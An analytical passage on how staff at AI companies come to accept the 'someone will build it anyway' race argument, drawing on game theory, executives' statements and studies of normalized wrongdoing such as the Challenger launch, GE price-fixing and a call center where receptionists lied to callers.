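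Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing is itself dangerous, including for the winner. The effect of their objection is easier to see with a cost added to the game. Suppose that each side that races imposes an expected loss of *c* on both sides, because an AI disaster would not stay in one country. Two racers then get 2 − 2*c* each, a lone racer gets 4 − *c*, and a side that holds back against a racer gets −*c*. If A thinks that B will race with probability *q*, the advantage of racing over holding back is

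*q*(2 − *c*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *c*) = 1 − *c* + *q*

A gains by racing only if *q* is greater than *c* − 1. If the danger is small (*c* below 1), A should race no matter what B does, as in the original game. If it is very large (*c* above 2), A should hold back no matter what B does. Between these values, A's best choice depends on what it expects of B. At *c* = 1.5, for example, A should race if it thinks B is more likely than not to race.

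The belief that a rival will certainly race therefore matters most when the danger is serious but not overwhelming. People in a company get this belief from its shared story. Someone who repeats "they will build it anyway" is assuming that *q* is 1, in which case holding back is the better choice only if the loss is larger than 2.

### The argument in the companies' own words

Sam Altman made the argument to Elon Musk before OpenAI existed, in an email of 25 May 2015. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that "if it's going to happen anyway," it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence of what Altman believed than a public statement would be, because he was not writing for regulators or the press. But he was trying to interest a wealthy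 man who was known to fear AI, so he may have tailored the argument to Musk.

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI treated a race as something to avoid. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the company's concern that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions." OpenAI therefore made an unusual promise that if another careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

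By 2023 the race had become a selling point. Anthropic told potential investors in a pitch deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles." *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects this and similar statements. A pitch deck is meant to raise money, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's staff believed. But once the press had reported it, rivals could read it, and it gave them a reason to hurry.

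From 2024, the rival was increasingly China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI's safety staff, wrote in June 2024 that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an October 2024 essay that democracies might turn a lead in AI into a lasting advantage. In January 2025 he wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing geopolitical rivals in an August 2026 essay.

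Accounts of what employees think are rarer than leaders' essays. Karen Hao, a journalist who spoke to more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees for her book *Empire of AI* (2025), describes one camp that expected AI to bring abundance and another that feared catastrophe. In her account, both concluded that people like themselves had to be in control. Hao is a critic of the industry, and OpenAI did not cooperate with the book.

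When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, he wrote that the technology it and similar companies were building had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic was not immune to the pressures of the race. He explained that he was joining anyway because he thought he could do more good inside the company.

Anthropic's shortest statement of the argument is in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and values it wants its Claude models to have. There, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet", reasoning that if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. Anthropic uses the constitution in training, so it teaches the argument to its models as well as its staff.

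Over eleven years, the rival in these statements changed from Google to unnamed competitors and then to China, while the conclusion that the speaker's own project should be in front stayed almost the same. The change may only reflect events, because OpenAI did face Google in 2015 and Chinese companies later became serious competitors. Still, what a worried company should do depends on who the rival is. If the rival is another American company, a law that binds both would end the problem, while a Chinese rival calls for an international agreement. A company that switches between the two rivals can cite the Chinese threat to oppose the law that would restrain its American competitors.

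Some AI companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed restrictions on training AI with copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a law article, calls the claim that a nation must give up safety oversight to win the race "Regulation Sacrifice", and finds that both companies and governments make it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the industry has promoted the contest with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. Executives' statements to Congress are poor evidence of what they believe, but their staff hear them too.

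### What the argument does inside a company

People who accept the race argument can come to feel that the danger of AI obliges them to build it. Suppose employees think AI built by their own company would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, and AI built by a careless rival a 20% risk. Building it first would then lower the risk by 10 percentage points. If new evidence doubles both estimates, building it first would lower the risk by 20 points, so by this reasoning they have twice as much reason to continue. At NASA, a sufficiently alarming finding about the O-rings would have been a reason to stop, but people who reason this way can treat a finding about the danger of AI as a reason to hurry.

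The same premise can justify concessions that have little to do with each other. In July 2025 WIRED published a memo in which Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from Gulf states, although he expected the money to benefit authoritarian leaders. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without this capital, and that Anthropic had failed to persuade the industry as a whole to refuse it. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Seven months later Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its promise to pause. In both cases the company had first tried to hold everyone to a standard, then gave it up because others would not follow.

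Amodei openly told his staff that he was not thrilled about the decision, and gave his reasons. A rationalization can be honest, and an honest one probably works better on people who pride themselves on facing facts.

Each company's speed also becomes evidence to the others that they are in a race. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) examines this reasoning through an imaginary company, OpenMind, that wants to harm a digital copy of a human mind because its competitors will do the same. Companies that all reasoned this way would together create the competition they feared, which would be weaker if they all ignored the argument. The paper adds that the leading company has a special duty not to intensify the race, because it is the one the others are chasing.

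The history of the leading companies partly fits this pattern. Altman proposed OpenAI as an alternative to Google. A group of OpenAI staff, several of whom worried about its approach to safety, left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its only declared goal is to build a safe superintelligence. In each case, people who worried about how others would build AI started another company to build it. Nobody can know how fast the field would have moved without them, but Google had more competitors in 2024 than in 2015, partly because of the founders' worries.

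### Dangers people do not see and dangers they accept

NASA's engineers approved flights they believed were safe, whereas many people at AI companies believe that what they are building could kill everyone and give the race as a reason to build it anyway. This reasoning is therefore closer to Ashforth and Anand's rationalization than to the drift Vaughan described.

Kaptein and van Helvoort's model of neutralizations helps place the race argument by ranking excuses according to how much a person has already conceded. People who distort the facts concede nothing. People who argue that the norm does not apply have accepted the facts, and people who blame the circumstances have also accepted that they are breaking a norm. Companies under attack often start by disputing the facts. *The Limits of Corporate Social Responsibility* describes how corporate decision-makers facing public censure and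 regulation at first rejected reformers' arguments and then contested them. The heads of the leading AI companies conceded the main fact early, when they signed a statement that AI could cause human extinction, so their remaining defense is to blame the circumstances.

Which remedies would work depends on whether people already see the danger. If they do not, better information may stop them. Barkett and colleagues, who think AI companies are drifting much as NASA did, recommend that companies treat each safe release as precedent rather than proof and produce new safety evidence for each generation of models. This would help a team that has grown complacent about a particular model. It would do much less for people who already expect a serious chance of disaster, since more evidence of danger would only confirm what they say. They would need different information, such as evidence about what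 their rivals would do if they stopped.

Barkett and colleagues also want companies to answer safety objections in writing. A company that justifies its decisions by the AI race could meet this requirement by giving that same answer every time. The requirement would be more useful if the answer also had to state what would have changed the decision.

Both kinds of normalization can occur in the same company, and even in the same person. A researcher may think that superintelligence could end the world and also believe that the model being tested is harmless because the last five releases went well. If the researcher is wrong about the model, race framing did not cause the mistake, but it may explain why there was so little time to find it.

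Competition can also weaken safety work without changing anyone's mind. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and proposes the term "ethics suppression" for formal oversight that has little influence on decisions. Safety staff may lack the power to challenge a release, run out of time to review it, or share responsibility with so many other departments that nobody is accountable. Frimpong treats this as a structural problem, not a rejection of ethics. The study relies on public documents and reports, so it cannot show what people inside these companies thought. It does offer a simpler explanation for some apparent rationalization, since employees may reject the race argument and still be unable to act on their view.

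### The case for the argument

Calling an argument a rationalization does not refute it. The article on AWB's lawyers distinguishes the word's ordinary meaning, explaining something on a rational basis, from its psychological meaning, justifying an act in a way that glosses over its real motive. Race framing can be a rationalization in both senses. An engineer may sincerely and correctly believe that a worse company would take the lead if hers stopped, and may also be glad that this belief lets her keep a fascinating, well-paid job.

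Timing alone may not separate a reason from an excuse, because excuses can also come before the act, as Sykes and Matza argued. Altman's email came before OpenAI, but that does not show that it gave a reason rather than an excuse. Experiments have not settled whether excuses help to cause corruption or only follow it. To test this, Rabl and Kühlmann (2009), in *Why or why not?*, had university and high school students play a business simulation in which they could act corruptly. The justifications that players gave afterwards mostly stressed their good intentions. Other research that ESMT Berlin reviews finds that excuses lead to misconduct and that misconduct also leads to excuses.

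The claim that careful companies do useful work at the frontier is also plausible. Safety researchers learn things from advanced models that they could not learn from weaker ones, and they would even without a race. Anthropic also does not present competition as a complete excuse. It writes in Claude's constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would probably develop AI more cautiously, and that it takes "full responsibility" for its actions regardless. A company that cited the race only to deny responsibility would have no reason to add this.

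### Evidence against the premises

The claim that someone will build it anyway is weaker about China than about American companies. In a 2025 essay, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a race between the superpowers toward decisive dominance was largely a fiction, though it could be self-fulfilling. He granted that AI might at some point allow a leader to keep its advantage indefinitely, but disputed that China was already racing for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also thought in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) found that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence." The two papers share two authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first, and "not yet" allows that China's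 position could change. President Trump's declaration in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" may have encouraged such a change.

AI companies really are racing each other. Several release new frontier models within months of one another, and none of these papers shows that if one stopped, the others would too. The first premise is therefore strongest for rivals in the same country, which a national law could restrain.

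The premise that a careful builder makes the world safer has a different weakness. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A careful builder might avoid one of them, a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with ours, but care would help less with the other four. A country might start a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first, however responsible the rival's engineers were. Whoever gained control of AGI might misuse it. Rapid change might overwhelm one institution after another until societies could not recover. Competition might lead people to gradually hand over power to AI systems that did exactly as they were told. Some of these dangers grow with speed, so a careful company that speeds up the race may increase them.

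The size of this effect matters a great deal. Suppose that four companies are equally likely to build the decisive system first. The careful one would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and each of the others 20%. If the careful company's presence has no effect on its rivals, the overall risk is

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 20% = 17.5%

Without the careful company, it would be 20%, so taking part lowers the risk by 2.5 points. Now suppose that its presence makes the others hurry, which raises their risk from 20% to *x*. Taking part is still worthwhile only if

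0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × *x* < 20%, which means *x* < 23.3%

If the rivals became slightly more reckless, raising their risk from 20% to above 23.3%, the careful company would do more harm than good. The calculation favors the careful company, because it assumes the company stays just as careful under pressure. Nobody has measured how much one developer's progress changes another's behavior, and Fernández Domingos and Han's laboratory race produced only weak evidence that people copy a rival's unsafe choices.

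The conclusion that a company must keep up also assumes it has no other way to influence its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think cooperation and deterrence can change what the opponent does. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests that companies could start by working together on safety research. A company that only asks whether it is ahead will not find out whether its rivals would agree to that.

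### What would change the conclusion

Evidence against its premises would defeat the race argument. For example, the claim that someone will build the technology anyway would fail if there were evidence that a rival would stop if the company did. Evidence that the company's progress makes its rivals more reckless would weaken the claim that the world is safer with a careful builder in front.

A third finding would be that nobody can control the technology. Amadori and colleagues describe what they call the extinction doctrine, whose supporters expect humanity to lose control of superintelligent AI because control methods will not be ready in time. If the doctrine is right, the careful company's 10% risk and the careless company's 20% risk both rise toward 100%, and it no longer matters which company builds it first. An employee who becomes more worried about AI in general may feel more committed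 to the race, as in the earlier example, but one who loses faith in the company's safety methods loses the reason for taking part.

Companies have written down a few such conditions. OpenAI's 2018 charter included one, that a careful rival project was close to success, but OpenAI would judge whether any rival qualified. The commitments to delay in Anthropic's current policy also depend on what its competitors are doing.

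Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to pause general releases of new advanced models is the best evidence that a company can act against the race argument. Its leaders put something else ahead of releasing first. But a company that pauses releases can still build stronger models for its own use, and so stay in the race.

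## How new hires learn to see the risk as normal

A company's shared reason for building dangerous technology lasts only if later hires accept it, and in a fast-growing company they soon outnumber the people who were there before them. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who joined OpenAI in May 2024, wrote a year later that he was already "in the top 30% by tenure," according to Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI's Culture of Secrets and Chaos* (2025). That means about 70% of his colleagues had arrived after him. Ashforth and Anand's account of socialization dates from 2003, but the idea that people learn wrongdoing at work is much older.

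### Learning crime from colleagues

In the 1930s most criminologists blamed crime on poverty and on conditions they associated with it, such as slums, bad families and low intelligence. In *White-Collar Criminality*, Sutherland (1940) objected that their data came from courts and prisons, which rarely dealt with upper-class offenders. He collected evidence of crime among respectable people. In 1908, for example, US bank examiners reported finding violations of the law in 75% of the banks they inspected over three months.

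Few of these people were poor, so Sutherland proposed a cause other than poverty, differential association. People learn crime from others who already practice it, while having little close contact with people who obey the law. Whether someone becomes a criminal depends largely on how often and how closely he deals with each group. In Sutherland's sketch, future white-collar criminals grow up in good homes, leave college "with some idealism" and, "with little selection on their part," end up in businesses where crime is "practically a folkway." A businessman who would rather obey the law "is driven by his competitors to adopt their methods."

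Sutherland offered this as a hypothesis and called his figures illustrations. The figures suggest that crime was common in business, but they don't show how people came to take part in it. Dishonest people might have sought out dishonest trades, and Sutherland gave no evidence that recruits had little part in choosing their trade.

A price-fixing case later produced detailed testimony on this point. In February 1961 executives of General Electric, Westinghouse and other makers of heavy electrical equipment came before a federal judge in Philadelphia. According to Time's *The Great Conspiracy*, they had fixed prices and rigged bids on about $7 billion of equipment over seven years. In *White Collar Crime*, the criminologist Gilbert Geis lists church deacons, a bank director and a little league organizer among the defendants. The judge sentenced seven men to jail and gave 24 others suspended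 sentences.

The defendants pleaded guilty or no contest, so there was no public trial, but a Senate subcommittee later questioned the main figures. *The Strange Ethics of the Organization Man* (Kennedy, 1963) draws on about 1,500 pages of the subcommittee's published record. One witness remembered going to meetings with competitors in 1919, and most traced the practice in their product lines to the 1930s. By the time they reached positions of responsibility, it was already "a way of life." The meetings continued through deaths and transfers because replacements fitted in easily.

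General Electric's directive 20.5, which dated from 1946, ordered employees to obey the antitrust laws, and the company's legal department periodically mailed out copies for them to sign. But the company had taught its managers to deal only with their direct superior. Clarence Burke, one of the convicted managers, complained that his superiors had never passed the directive down to him themselves. A new manager could therefore learn from his boss to do things that the directive prohibited.

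The testimony names only one person who refused. Walter Rauber, who ran switchgear marketing, signed the directive and then would not talk to competitors. When Burke was in line for Rauber's job in 1951, his new boss told him that Rauber was "not broad enough for the job" and that the company would expect Burke to be. By Burke's account, Rauber's superiors replaced him with a more willing man, so even this classic case of learned crime depended partly on whom the company selected.

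The witnesses had a motive to say they had inherited the practice, since this made them look less guilty. They also knew outsiders would condemn the practice. They kept their companies' names off hotel registers and put false cities on their expense claims, and some lied to General Electric's own lawyers. Kennedy thought they stayed loyal to the conspiracy because it gave them a community. A marketing manager often had more in common with his counterpart at a rival firm than with the executives at his own headquarters. This resembles the close contact Sutherland had in mind, except that the people a manager learned from could work for a competitor.

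### How groups bring newcomers in

Mergen and colleagues summarize Ashforth and Anand's account of three ways a group draws newcomers into corruption. The group can offer them incentives to comply (co-optation), gradually deepen their involvement (incrementalism), or put them in situations that make them complicit and so bind them to the group (compromise).

Suppose an AI company hires someone to test its models for dangerous abilities. Her manager praises her for finishing her first report before a launch, and her bonus reflects it (co-optation). For the next model she agrees to skip one minor test, and for the model after that, a whole group of tests (incrementalism). Then one result worries her, but there is no time to repeat the test, so she signs the report anyway. If she raises the worry later, she will have to explain why she signed (compromise). Nobody in this example argues with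 her or means any harm. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch were in a similar position, because they had cleared earlier flights in their own analyses.

Newcomers often have doubts at first. Anand told the University of Arkansas that corrupt groups encourage them to blame these doubts on their naivety. Colleagues act as if the practice were normal, and they praise a newcomer who adopts it as "aggressive" or "loyal." In technical work this is hard to detect because newcomers do know less than their colleagues, and many of their early worries are mistaken. A good team would also tell a new tester that some alarming results are harmless, but unlike a corrupt group, it would show her the evidence and sometimes find that she was right.

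Groups can also avoid having to persuade new hires. According to Anand, members of corrupt groups are usually more alike than members of other groups, and corrupt groups may take particular care to recruit people who already accept the practice. Some recruits learned it in an earlier job or industry, which he calls presocialization. Others are members' friends or relatives who seem receptive, or at least undecided.

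Ashforth later extended the argument to lawful work. In *Normalization* (*Human Resource Management*, 2025), he argues that organizations get new recruits to dispose of bombs, slaughter animals or work in polar research stations by making the extraordinary seem more ordinary. They place newcomers in a social cocoon, where control relies largely on shared values, and give them a clear frame and ideology for the work.

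Organizations choose promising recruits and combine seemingly opposite methods. They strip away parts of a recruit's old identity (divestiture) while affirming what the recruit already brings (investiture). They introduce the work in small steps (incrementalism) but also put recruits straight into it (immersion). Routine makes the work familiar, and the organization helps recruits cope with the stress.

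Ashforth holds that this process is largely the same whether an organization pursues a desirable goal or extremism, and whether or not its methods are desirable. If he is right, finding the process at an AI company would not show that the company was doing anything wrong. A good bomb disposal team teaches recruits both to stay calm around explosives and to follow the procedure every time. The similar question at an AI company is whether new staff stay strict about safeguards as they grow calmer about the technology.

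### A call center where lying was part of the job

Ashforth's article sets out a theory. *Trusted to Deceive* (Jenkins and Delbridge, 2017) gives the closest look at newcomers going through such a process. It describes a British call center, which the researchers call VoiceTel, where receptionists answered the phone for other businesses and pretended to be in those businesses' offices. This was legal, but the service depended on callers not finding out. The researchers had set out to study what work was like in a high-quality call center, and added questions about deception once receptionists began to talk about it.

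VoiceTel had grown from four employees in 2000 to 97 at the time of the study in 2007. Over nine months, the researchers interviewed 66 people: 48 receptionists, 15 support staff and three senior managers. They also spent a day beside a receptionist, watched others handle calls and sat in on a recruitment day, including the meeting to choose the successful candidates. All 48 receptionists were women, and 30 of them discussed lying.

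The company had not advertised a job for two years. It relied on employees to recommend friends and relatives, and paid £250 for a successful recommendation. One of the owners, whom the study calls Laura, said she would hire someone with the right attitude, meaning a devotion to customer service, "even if they've never seen a computer in their lives." Candidates spent part of the recruitment day sitting with receptionists as they took calls, so they could hear the deception before they took the job. The receptionists then told the company who would fit in.

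New receptionists trained for about six weeks beside an established one. They listened to calls, learned the software and joined a team only when experienced colleagues thought they were ready. Their team leaders and colleagues taught them useful lies. A receptionist who could not give a caller directions to the office would say she was new to the area or only temping. Another would say her client must be nearby because she could see his keys on the desk. Some clients worked alone but wanted their businesses to seem bigger, so their receptionists told callers that the sales team's lines were all busy.

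Many of the women had found lying hard at first. Delia remembered her first lies as "awful." Roberta used to stutter because she knew she was lying, but she said the lies now "just sort of roll off my tongue." With practice, lying became a skill the women took pride in, and several drew on acting techniques. Colleagues admired the best liars and retold their stories. In the most famous one, a caller kept demanding directions and asked the receptionist whether she was stupid, until the receptionist said she was blind.

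The owners never told anyone which lies to tell. Their technology allowed them to monitor individual calls, but they did not, and they let each receptionist work out with each client how far to go. They also treated staff generously, with interest-free loans, evenings out and, once, £50 notes hidden under the chairs. The women felt trusted and wanted to repay that trust. They lied most readily for the clients they knew best. Jenkins and Delbridge conclude that this freedom helped make lying normal, because the receptionists came to see it as their own choice.

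The receptionists justified their lies in two ways that Sykes and Matza would have recognized. They appealed to a higher loyalty, to their clients and their employer, and they denied that callers were harmed, on the grounds that receptionists have always covered for their bosses. Yet they admitted they were lying, and one called herself a "professional liar." Like the Greek managers who openly condemned corruption, they got used to the practice even though they named it plainly.

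Jenkins and Delbridge studied a single company, VoiceTel, and do not claim that their findings apply elsewhere. Because they adopted Ashforth and Anand's model only after the fieldwork had begun, they could not examine every part of it systematically. They did not interview the callers. They also did not ask what recruits had known about the lying before they joined, so they cannot say how many had accepted it in advance. All the evidence of early discomfort comes from the recollections of women who still worked there. Anyone who never got used to lying could have left before the researchers arrived.

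The women's growing ease also had more than one cause. Melissa described her first weeks as "panic stations" because she had to concentrate on the call, pretend to be in the office and think of what to say all at once. Practice would have ended the panic even if her opinion of lying had stayed the same. Phillipa had become comfortable with lying faster than she had come to approve of it. She said it was fine now, but she still sometimes wished she could have given a caller real directions.

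For an ethnography of a new financial services call center, Brannan followed its sales agents through induction, training and their first weeks of work, which avoided relying on memory. He wanted to understand how new employees come to mis-sell products when nobody explicitly encourages them to. Watching people from their first day can show when a practice starts, but they may arrive with attitudes formed elsewhere. Such work is rare. In *Exploring Organizational Deception*, Jenkins and Delbridge (2020) found only a limited number of studies to review.

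### Joining an AI company

French-Owen had already founded a successful company when he joined OpenAI. He left in June 2025. According to *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (Shibu, 2025), he described no drama behind the decision, only a wish for a fresh start, so he had less reason to attack the company than an angry former employee would. In July he published *Reflections on OpenAI*, a long blog post about his year there, and other writers reprinted parts of it.

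OpenAI grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 during that year. VoiceTel, which the researchers who studied it thought was expanding rapidly, had grown by an average of about 58% a year. Suppose that every recruit spends six weeks beside an established colleague, as VoiceTel's did, and that nobody leaves. At 58% growth, training would take about three and a half weeks of each established employee's time a year. If a company tripled in a year, each established employee would have two recruits to train, which would take 12 weeks. Few companies would give up that much time, so many newcomers would have to learn from people almost as new as they were.

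People who arrive in such numbers can also change the company. Hasnain's *Reflections on OpenAI* quotes French-Owen on "a very significant Meta → OpenAI pipeline" among engineers. OpenAI reminded him of Meta in its early years, with a hugely popular app and "a desire to move really quickly." OpenAI's engineers had rebuilt TAO, a data system from Meta, for their own use. In Anand's terms, these recruits were presocialized, but they had learned elsewhere to build consumer software fast. Nothing in the passage suggests that they brought a view about whether AI might end the world.

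Some newcomers to an AI company may come to see a known danger as normal without anyone teaching them to accept it or rationalizing it. *Reflections on OpenAI* (Willison, 2025) quotes French-Owen's view that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos," the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. OpenAI began as a group of scientists and tinkerers, happened to produce an enormously successful app, and later wanted to sell to governments and businesses. Someone who joined the small research group had to form some opinion about the stakes. An engineer who moved from Meta in 2025 could see OpenAI as another fast-growing technology company and never have to justify joining it.

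French-Owen also described the company as secretive. Secrecy can create a partial social cocoon even though the race argument is public. An employee can discuss with friends whether anyone should build superintelligence, but she can discuss whether last week's test result was alarming only with colleagues, who are under the same deadlines. An organization can therefore explain its general reasons publicly while keeping secret the evidence that would show whether they apply to a particular model.

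New hires can also learn from deadlines. Shibu mentions a seven-week sprint that produced Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which is close to what Ashforth calls immersion. Someone who spends the first weeks of a job in a sprint learns what colleagues admire and what they leave for later. Newcomers will see safety checks as part of the work if the sprint includes them, but may come to see them as an obstacle if another team does them afterwards.

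Some ordinary employment practices could both attract people who already agree with a company and persuade those who do not. Asking applicants why the company's mission matters tends to screen out those with no answer, and it gets the others to make the company's case aloud before their first day. Recruiting through networks of people who worry about AI safety would bring in friends who share an outlook, much as VoiceTel's £250 bonus did. Employees who own shares gain when the company keeps up with its rivals, whatever they believed when they joined.

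Internal writing can work the same way. A new employee who read Amodei's memo on Gulf investment could learn how to reason about the next concession, and also that it is acceptable to mention the downsides.

### Did they change, or did they already agree?

People may join AI companies because they already accept the race argument, rather than being socialized into it there. Sutherland wrote that recruits did little choosing, but a skilled AI researcher can usually choose between several employers. Joe Carlsmith had made up his mind about the danger before he started at Anthropic. Several of the company's founders already shared concerns about safety when they worked at OpenAI, so their agreement cannot have come from Anthropic's culture.

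An invented example shows how selection can look like socialization. Suppose 30% of engineers in the industry accept the race argument, and an AI company hires 100 people, 70 of whom accept it. Over the next year, four of those 70 and six of the 30 doubters leave, and ten of the remaining doubters change their minds.

| Group | Accept | Doubt | Share who accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 engineers in the industry | 30 | 70 | 30% |
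| The 100 new hires | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Those who stay, if nobody changes their mind | 66 | 24 | 73% |
| Those who stay, after ten change their minds | 76 | 14 | 84% |

A survey of the staff at the end of the year would show that 84% accepted the argument, 54 points more than in the industry. Hiring accounts for 40 of those points, departures for about 3 and persuasion for about 11. A researcher who saw only the survey could easily credit the company's culture with the whole gap, because the result could be the same if persuasion accounted for most of it.

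The VoiceTel case suggests that selection and socialization can work on different things. The company looked for people devoted to customer service, then taught them that good service required lies. The devotion they brought to the job later justified the lying. An AI company that hires people because they care about safety could unintentionally do something similar. Their concern would be real, but at work they might learn that safety requires staying ahead of rivals. Carlsmith had accepted that argument before he joined, so he would count as selected, but an idealistic graduate who had never heard it might be socialized into it.

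Neither the price-fixing testimony nor the VoiceTel interviews can separate the two explanations, because both rely on people's memories of their earlier attitudes. Researchers would have to question people before and after they were hired, and keep in touch with those who left. An outside body would have to run the study and keep the answers from the company, since applicants would otherwise say what they thought the employer wanted to hear. The study would also need a comparison group, because opinions about AI have been changing quickly everywhere, and a new employee's views might have changed just as much in another job.

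People who have accepted an offer but not yet started would make a good comparison group, because they and the company have already chosen each other. Researchers could survey them on the same day as employees who started six months earlier, including any who had since left. If the two groups gave similar answers, selection would explain most of the agreement among staff. If those who had started were much more convinced that the risk was normal, socialization would be the better explanation, provided that the company had not changed whom it hired in the meantime.

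In the invented example, 70% of new hires accept the argument at the start and 80% do so a year later, if the researchers include the people who left. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% level of significance, they would need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.1² ≈ 290

people in each group. A company that adds 2,000 employees a year could supply that many, if it allowed the study.

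Staff at AI companies can give the same high estimate of AI's danger for years while their view of what the company should do about it changes. Most surveys would measure only the estimate and miss this change. Researchers should also ask each person to name a test result that ought to stop the company from training its next model, whatever its rivals were doing. Suppose a new employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and names such a result. If she still says 10% a year later but can no longer think of one, she has come to treat the danger as normal.

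## What happens to employees who object

Some employees never accept the danger as normal. They can still say what finding should stop the work, and they sometimes think they have seen one. Ashforth and Anand's model also covers these people, because a practice that depends on a shared justification is vulnerable to any insider who rejects that justification.

### Coaxing, then isolation

According to the University of Arkansas summary of the model, colleagues punish a doubter when the group's usual methods of persuasion fail. They begin in an "inclusionary" manner, using remarks and gestures to press him to conform while still treating him as one of them. If he holds out, they turn to derogatory comments and ostracism to try to make him quit.

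Ashforth and Anand thought open threats were a poor way to sustain a practice. Someone who complies out of fear knows why he is complying, so he has no need to change his mind, and he is more likely to resign or expose the group. Gentler pressure lets people believe they made their own choice, as the VoiceTel receptionists did.

Loyalty can keep people quiet even without pressure. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study that used 2010 survey data on nearly 3,000 US federal employees who knew of wrongdoing by another government employee. People in more cohesive groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a member of their own group. The researchers also ran an experiment with invented scenarios and nearly 300 online participants. The comparison with AI companies is loose, because employees there usually object to a lawful decision by the whole company, but these companies do recruit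 people who share a mission.

Roger Boisjoly, an experienced engineer at Thiokol, argued against launching Challenger. After the accident, he gave the presidential commission the memos in which he had warned his company months earlier. By his own account, an executive scolded him for making the company's problems public. Thiokol gave him a title in the effort to redesign the seals, but managers kept him away from NASA and out of most of the work.

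Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. According to his 2012 obituary in The New York Times, colleagues later shunned him, and a former friend threatened to leave his own children on Boisjoly's doorstep if Boisjoly wrecked the company. Boisjoly had headaches, double vision and depression. He went on sick leave and never returned. He sued Thiokol twice, and the courts dismissed both cases. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

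Many of these details come from Boisjoly, who had a legal dispute with the company. But William Rogers, the commission's chairman, also publicly criticized Thiokol for how it had treated the engineers who testified. When the friend threatened Boisjoly, he was worried about his own job and did not dispute anything Boisjoly had said about the seals.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the company's approval of the launch, and he too told the commission what had happened. Thiokol demoted him. NPR's 2021 obituary of McDonald recounts that Edward Markey, a member of Congress, then introduced a resolution that would have barred Thiokol from future NASA contracts for punishing its engineers. The company made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and McDonald was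 the more senior of the two men, but Thiokol promoted him only after a member of Congress threatened its NASA contracts.

### People who disapprove and stay silent

Most people who dislike a practice never object strongly enough for anyone to need to isolate them. *How Corruption is Tolerated in the Greek Public Sector* reports that only two of the first 53 managers in the study had told a superior about the corruption they saw. The researchers call the others' tolerance "second-order normalization."

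The managers gave four kinds of reason:

- They were resigned to corruption as a fact of life.
- They had become apathetic because they expected no justice.
- They thought the disciplinary system was too weak to punish anyone.
- They believed that Greek culture would not change.

Several employees had watched what happened to people who spoke up. One man objected when co-workers falsified attendance at seminars. His objection achieved nothing and turned the whole organization against him. Another employee reported forged documents, and a manager then told the district attorney that there had been no forgery. Others kept quiet just because they had heard rumors that offenders went unpunished. The researchers argue that once tolerating misconduct is the norm, the person who objects seems to be the one breaking the rules.

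The researchers invited only people who had seen corruption and interviewed them once, so the study cannot show how their tolerance developed. They also doubt that the pattern extends to most private companies, because shareholders, customers and regulators would punish a firm whose corruption became public. That protection is weaker when the danger is legal and already public, as when Anthropic described a possible catastrophe in a document written to sell shares.

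The study also suggests that reform should be easier where people tolerate a practice but still condemn it, since they would welcome someone else stopping it. An AI researcher who would never call for a halt alone might support one that the company or a government ordered.

### OpenAI in 2024

Three people who left OpenAI in the first half of 2024 later explained why. William Saunders, who had worked on safety, resigned in February. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, left in April because he had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached AGI. Jan Leike resigned in May as co-head of the superalignment team, which OpenAI had created to work out how to control AI smarter than people. He wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Sam Altman replied that Leike was right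 and that the company had much more to do.

Other former employees had said little, partly because OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed, Vox reported on 17 May. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo had refused, which he estimated cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

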